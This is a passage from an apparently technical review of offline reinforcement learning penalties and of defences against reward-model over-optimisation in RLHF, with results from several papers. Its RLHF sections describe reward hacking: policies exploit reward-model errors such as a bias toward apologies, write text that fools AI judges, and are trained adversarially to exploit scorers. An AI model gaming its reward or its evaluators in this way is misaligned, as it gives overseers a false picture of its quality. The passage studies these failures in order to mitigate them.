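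The smallest errors in the table are harder to interpret. The predictions are averages over recorded states, some of which may come from the middle of a run, while the actual return would normally be counted from the start. This mismatch could partly explain a difference of 4 or 7. The overestimates in the thousands and millions are too large for the mismatch to matter.

BEAR's results show why the prediction gap and policy quality need to be measured separately. On the medium data, BEAR's prediction was closer to the truth than conservative Q-learning's, but its policy scored 47.6 and conservative Q-learning's scored 58.0. On the mixture of medium and expert data, BEAR over-predicted by 66, far smaller than the ensembles' errors, but its policy scored 4.0.

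### Larger ensembles on the same robots

In the comparison above, Kumar and colleagues tested ensembles of at most 20 networks, and only on the hopper, which needs unusually large ones. As described earlier, An and colleagues needed 200 to 500 networks for the hopper but only 10 for the half-cheetah. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ensembles in general cannot control over-scoring.

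An and colleagues varied the number of networks in their ensembles and compared the results with conservative Q-learning, which uses a penalty instead. They used medium data from the half-cheetah and the hopper, with four runs for each setting. With enough networks, the ensembles outperformed conservative Q-learning by a large margin on both robots. An and colleagues report that this advantage extended to various other robots and kinds of data.

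EDAC achieved a similar result with fewer networks. It scored 102 on the hopper's medium data, far above conservative Q-learning's 58. The scores come from separate papers, so differences in the data or code may explain some of the gap. But Zhang and colleagues' gentler penalty came close to EDAC's score on similar data, so conservative Q-learning was probably too cautious there.

These results measure the return each policy earned, not the accuracy of its predicted value. A high return suggests that the ensemble ranked actions well, but it does not show that the ensemble's predictions were lower bounds or even close to correct. This may not matter to someone who only wants a good policy, but it matters to a hospital that needs to know how well a treatment policy is likely to work before using it.

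Large ensembles also take a lot of computing time. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the need for many networks as a weakness of the simple minimum, and presents EDAC as a response. The right number differs widely between robots, and someone working strictly offline cannot run the policy to find out whether 20 networks are enough. The strength of the penalty is similarly hard to choose offline, but a bad choice wastes less computing time because there are fewer networks to train.

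The penalty's advantage over a simple ensemble is clearest in the mazes. Conservative Q-learning made progress on the kind of tasks where Ghasemipour and colleagues' shared-target ensembles failed, although the group's independently trained networks did much better.

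## Whether the penalty works for language reward models

The control experiments train small networks on recorded rewards. A reward model for language is usually a language model itself, and it learns from comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt x and pick the one they prefer, and training fits

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers then train a language model, the policy, to write responses that score highly.

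In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far. Asking people to judge every response would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model supply the true scores and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimised against a small model, its scores kept rising, while the true scores rose at first and then fell. This is *reward-model over-optimisation*, which many papers call reward hacking. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Gao and colleagues with also finding that more preference data and larger reward models both reduce the problem.

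*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model with a simple error. It had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

Newer measurements show the same rise and fall when the true score is whether a checkable answer is correct. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter model answer each school mathematics problem many times, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem. On varied reasoning tasks far from mathematics, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

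### Keeping the policy close

The usual defence is *KL regularisation*, which trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference policy, normally the model before RLHF, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The weight η sets how much each departure costs. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

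π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/η).

With η = 0.05, over-scoring a response by 0.1 makes it 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. KL regularisation therefore limits how far the policy can follow the reward model's errors, but does not correct them. It also penalises the policy for moving towards better responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that this restricts the policy too much, and proposes a limit based on the reward model's internal features. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy matter little, and reports better results than a KL penalty across several tasks.

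### Discounting doubtful responses

Ensembles of reward models are the other common defence. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that they help, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

The usual ways of combining an ensemble are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula,

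−t log E[exp(−r/t)],

where the average runs over the possible scores and t is a positive number. If three reward models give a response 1, 2 and 3, a very large t gives their mean, 2. With t = 1 the result is 1.69, and as t shrinks towards zero it approaches the minimum, 1. For moderately large t, the formula is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2t. So the choice between these rules is largely a choice of how cautious to be. None of them removes an error that all the models share.

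Disagreement is also a poor guide to quality among ordinary responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed, and measured how the models' disagreement correlated with the true score. The correlation was −0.05 on typical responses and −0.70 on responses generated to make the two models disagree. Subtracting disagreement everywhere may therefore add noise to most scores, but large disagreements are still worth looking for.

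Yu, Wu and Block instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They then subtract the network's prediction error from the score, assuming the error will be larger on unusual responses. The table gives peak accuracy and accuracy with 512 answers.

| Test | Reward model | Reward model minus discount | Discount alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
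| Harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The last column gives the results of picking the most typical answer without using the reward model. This does best on two of the three tests, so much of the penalty's gain seems to come from relying less on a poor reward model. The penalty looks useful for avoiding collapse, but these results don't show that it can pick out answers that are both unusual and good.

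### Penalising the best of n responses

Pessimistic reward fine-tuning changes the reward model itself. Xu and colleagues start from an ordinary reward model and a base policy trained to imitate the responses in the dataset, then repeat these steps:

1. For each prompt in a batch, draw n responses from the base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw another response to the same prompt from a reference policy.
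3. Update the reward model to lower the first score relative to the second, while still fitting the human preferences.

The loss is

E[r(x, y)] over the best of n − E[r(x, y)] over the reference policy + β · preference loss,

where the preference loss is the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the recorded comparisons.

Training a policy against a reward model that keeps changing tends to be unstable. Best-of-n avoids this, because it needs no such training.

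Using best-of-n as the optimiser also avoids a problem with the design methods. Trabucco and colleagues hold the end points of gradient ascent fixed during each update, which changed where training settled in the earlier one-parameter example. With best-of-n, holding the sample fixed gives the correct gradient except at an exact tie, where the loss has a kink. A small update can change which response wins only when two responses have almost equal scores, so the switch has no first-order effect on the winning score.

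An example shows how strong the penalty is. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. People prefer A with probability p, the reference policy always writes B, and n is large enough that both responses appear in every batch. Let d be A's score minus B's. If d is positive, best-of-n picks A and the loss is

d − β(p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log σ(−d)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(d) = p − 1/β. With β = 10, the value Xu and colleagues use, if people prefer A 80% of the time, the reward model learns 70%, so A still wins but by less. If people prefer A 55% of the time, the scores settle at a tie. The formula gives 45%, which would put B ahead, but best-of-n would then pick B too and the penalty would disappear, so training would push the scores back together. In this extreme case, the penalty turns every preference weaker than 60% into a tie.

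A response that appears in no comparison lacks even this protection, however good or bad it is, just as an unrecorded action does in conservative Q-learning.

### A theorem about best-of-n

Xu and colleagues prove that the final best-of-n policy is nearly as good as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The other policy must use the same base policy and the same n, but it can choose with any reward model in the class, including the true one. The proof assumes that the class contains the true reward, that scores lie between −R and R, and that training finds the exact solution. The other policy's advantage in true reward is then, with high probability, at most

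(1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) √(6 log(M/δ)) / (4√N).

N is the number of comparisons, M measures the size of the class of reward models, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage, which is how wrong a reward model can be about the other policy relative to how wrong it is on the data. The printed definition of C appears to lack a square root in its denominator. Without the root, C would be infinite for almost any flexible class of reward models, because the denominator shrinks faster than the numerator as a reward model approaches the true one.

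The bound gets worse quickly as the range of scores widens. Increasing R from 1 to 3 multiplies the first factor by about 32, so the same guarantee needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for calculating numerical guarantees.

One step of the proof also needs more than the stated assumptions. It treats the final reward model as the best one for a fixed policy, but training minimises a loss in which the policy changes with the reward model. The two agree if, for instance, the class of reward models is convex and no responses tie. Neural networks don't guarantee convexity, and the example above shows how the penalty can create ties.

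The larger gap is between the theorem and the paper's most striking experiment, which trains a policy with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and removes the KL regularisation term. The theorem does not cover such a policy. Best-of-64, the optimiser that generated the penalised samples, returns any response at most 64 times as often as the base policy writes it, so its KL divergence from the base policy cannot exceed log 64, or about 4.2. The PPO policy ended with a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the reference policy is the same network as the base policy but sampled with less randomness. Even so, PPO clearly moved much further than best-of-64 can.

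### Summaries and film reviews

The main test is a standard task, summarising Reddit posts. Every policy and reward model has about 1 billion parameters. A language model with 32 billion parameters compares each summary with a human-written one, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which it picks the policy's summary.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL charge | KL divergence | Win rate without KL charge | KL divergence |
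|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 11.6 | 40.8 | 114.0 |
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |

Without a KL term, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model became almost useless, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward model did well. This is strong evidence that the penalty helps. The second policy did well even far from the reference policy, which suggests that distance is a crude measure of risk.

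But the ordinary reward model with KL regularisation scored 40.2, 0.6 points less than the best pessimistic run. The penalty can therefore replace KL regularisation on this task, but it does not clearly improve on it. Combining the two gave 36.0, which is consistent with over-conservatism. Xu and colleagues list only one KL weight, 0.05, and a better-tuned one might have closed the gap or reversed it.

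Direct comparisons are somewhat more favourable to the penalty. The judge preferred the penalised policy's summaries to those of the ordinary KL-regularised policy 57.2% of the time. It preferred them to those from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on human preferences without a separate reward model, 50.1% of the time, effectively a draw.

In best-of-n selection, the penalty raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 samples. That is a large gain, but the results for other values of n make it harder to interpret:

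| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 38.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary | 28.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 |

The ordinary reward model's win rate never fell in this range and was highest with 128 samples, where the penalty's lead had narrowed to 2.6 points. So the penalty improved the selections, but the test stopped before the over-optimisation that the penalty is meant to prevent. The runs by Yu, Wu and Block, which went up to 512 samples, would be a harder test.

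The second task is to continue a film review so that it sounds positive. The model that judges the result also supplied the training preferences, so its score is the true score by construction. The pessimistic policy scored 98.3 and DPO scored 95.0. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second random seed, and the average over the two runs was 96.1 for the pessimistic policy and still 95.0 for DPO. The pessimistic policy therefore scored about 93.9 on the second run, below DPO. With two runs per method, its lead on this task could easily be luck.

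On the summaries, the penalty averaged 41.4 over two runs and the ordinary KL-regularised policy averaged 40.5, so the difference is small but at least repeatable.

The AI judge is another reason for caution, because a policy far from its reference may write text that fools the judge as well as the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues collected responses meant to exploit a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and paired each with an ordinary response. Human annotators agreed that the exploiting response was worse in 83% of cases, while a language model with 405 billion parameters rated it worse in only 24%. Part of the difference comes from a stricter rule for the AI judge, which had to give the same answer when the order of the responses was swapped. Even so, a win rate from an AI judge is weaker evidence than a checkable answer, particularly for an unregularised policy.

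### Checking the samples before lowering them

The conservative penalty lowers the score of whatever the optimiser finds, whereas Bukharin and colleagues first try to establish that a response deserves a lower score. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. A response goes into the training data only if it scores above the average for ordinary responses and the gap between the two models' scores is unusually large. It is then paired with a good ordinary response in a new comparison and labelled as the rejected one.

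They add about 1,000 such comparisons to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 comparisons made the final policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses resembled each other and the reward model overfitted to them.

The new comparisons also lower scores more gently than the conservative penalty, whose gradient on a sample's score is constant. The gradient from a comparison shrinks as the reward model learns it, and is about 5% of its maximum once the rejected response scores three points below the preferred one.

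With reward models and policies of 8 billion parameters, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. They were also more stable than policies trained on ensembles, including one that subtracted the standard deviation. The policy's best score hardly changed. The repair is therefore more useful to developers who don't know when to stop training than to those who can test the policy often and stop at the right moment. This benefit resembles the steadier search that Trabucco and colleagues found in design. The process takes three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

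Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the screening will miss a response that both reward models over-score. Best-of-n with the conservative penalty would catch such a response, if the base policy ever generates it, because that method doesn't rely on a second reward model. But it also lowers the scores of good responses that a check against a second reward model would have left unchanged.

### Altered text

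Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, need neither a second reward model nor a trained adversary. They alter a response in a way that should not improve it, for example by damaging words or inserting an irrelevant sentence, and add a loss whenever the altered version scores higher than the original:

max(0, r(altered) − r(original))².

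Here the designer knows which of the two should score lower, whereas the conservative penalty can't assume that a best-of-n response should. The loss is also zero once the order is right, so it doesn't keep pushing scores down, but it covers only faults the designer thought of. Their combined method adds small, less specific disturbances to the reward model's internal representation of the text.

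They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters this way and used each to train a policy of the same size. A language model then compared the policies on 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy from the medium-strength reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against the policy from the ordinary reward model and lost 42.6%, with the rest ties. With the stronger KL penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. These differences are small but statistically significant, and the new policies stayed closer to the reference.

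Results did not differ significantly between medium and high strength in either case. This is encouraging because it suggests that the exact strength may matter less here than α and τ did in design. The high-strength reward model predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the ordinary one but produced a better policy, so a developer who chooses the strength by held-out accuracy alone could reject a reward model that works well. Two settings are too few to show where the strength begins to do harm. Every run also kept a KL penalty, so the study doesn't test whether robust training can replace one.

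As with the design methods, training against one way of finding high scores gave limited protection against another. In tests on smaller reward models, the combined training cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.3% to 0.03%. An attack that replaced words with plausible alternatives needed more steps but still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%.

### A supervised loss in place of samples

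In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF: Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) obtain a similar penalty without generating any responses to penalise. They argue that the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains a model to imitate given responses, implicitly acts as an adversarial regulariser.

The formula for the best KL-regularised policy explains the connection. If π_r is the best policy for a reward model r, rearranging the formula gives

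r(x, y) = η log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. The average reward of π_r, after subtracting its KL charge, is exactly c(x). Its advantage over some set of baseline responses is therefore

c(x) − E[r(x, y)] = −η E[log π_r(y|x)] + a constant,

with y drawn from the baseline responses. The left side is a conservative penalty: the optimiser's score minus the baseline's. The right side is the supervised loss on the baseline responses. Lowering one lowers the other, so a developer can add an imitation term to DPO and get the effect of penalising an optimiser that she never runs. Kostrikov and colleagues used a closely related identity to connect conservative Q-learning with imitation.

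The saving depends on KL regularisation, because the formula for π_r doesn't hold without it. Xu and colleagues object that this regularisation adds pessimism that the penalty makes unnecessary. In their tests, the method scored 34.0 on summaries and 93.5 on film reviews, below plain DPO on both. These tests were run by a competitor on two small tasks, but they show no benefit from the added term.

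### New labels instead of lower scores

All these methods rely on a guess that a response is over-scored. A developer who can still collect human judgements can check the guess with *iterated RLHF*, in which she trains a policy, collects new preferences on its responses, retrains the reward model and starts again. Responses that the reward model scored too highly will lose their comparisons, while unfamiliar but excellent ones will win theirs and retraining will raise their scores, which no conservative penalty can do.

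Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this using small models, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the true score collapsed and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at high divergences.

Training on the comparisons from every round worked better than training on only the latest round's comparisons or on a sample of constant size. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the safest choice, because policies that had already over-optimised were hard to correct with a better reward model. Averaging the scores of the reward models from all the rounds did no better than using the newest model alone. Taking the minimum of their scores worked well only with the larger of two sizes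 of reward model.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth because each new policy can leave the region that the last set of comparisons covered. New labels are therefore a better correction than a penalty applied without them, but they can be collected only after each policy has been trained.

Developers could combine the two approaches, although Wolf and colleagues did not try this. The best-of-n responses whose scores pessimistic fine-tuning lowers are also the ones most worth having people label, for the reason Ma and Zhao give for auditing winners. A developer with a small budget could collect labels for some of them and penalise the rest.

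### Short runs and long runs

Any of these repairs is an edit to a reward model, and testing an edit normally takes a full RLHF run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, show that a developer can predict some of the result beforehand. She draws several responses to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and new reward models. If f measures some feature of a response, such as its length or the number of headings, the feature should change in proportion to

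Cov(f, r_new − r_old),

the covariance among responses to the same prompt. They made controlled edits to a reward model, fixed their forecasts in advance, and trained policies with 1.7 billion parameters. The forecasts explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps.

This leaves out two of the eight edits. Both lowered the reward for headings and raised it for closing summaries, and the resulting policies wrote very long responses. With one of the edits, 48% of responses hit the length limit. Any penalty could have a similar problem, because lowering the score of one exploited feature can lead the policy to exploit another.

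Predicting over-scoring itself was harder. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast accurately ranked the edits by their effect on the gap between the reward model's score and the true score, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the controlled edits had reversed. Three realistic upgrades to the reward model kept their order, so the ranking doesn't always reverse, but a repair that looks best in a short run may be among the worst in a long one.

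The forecast may be least informative for the conservative penalty. Suppose an edit lowers the score of every response with a certain fault by 0.4. If half of the policy's responses have the fault, the covariance is −0.1. If only 2% have it, the covariance is −0.008, so the forecast is for almost no change. The best of 64 responses is rare by construction, so a penalty on such responses can seem to have little effect at the start of a run but matter a great deal once the policy has learned to produce them.
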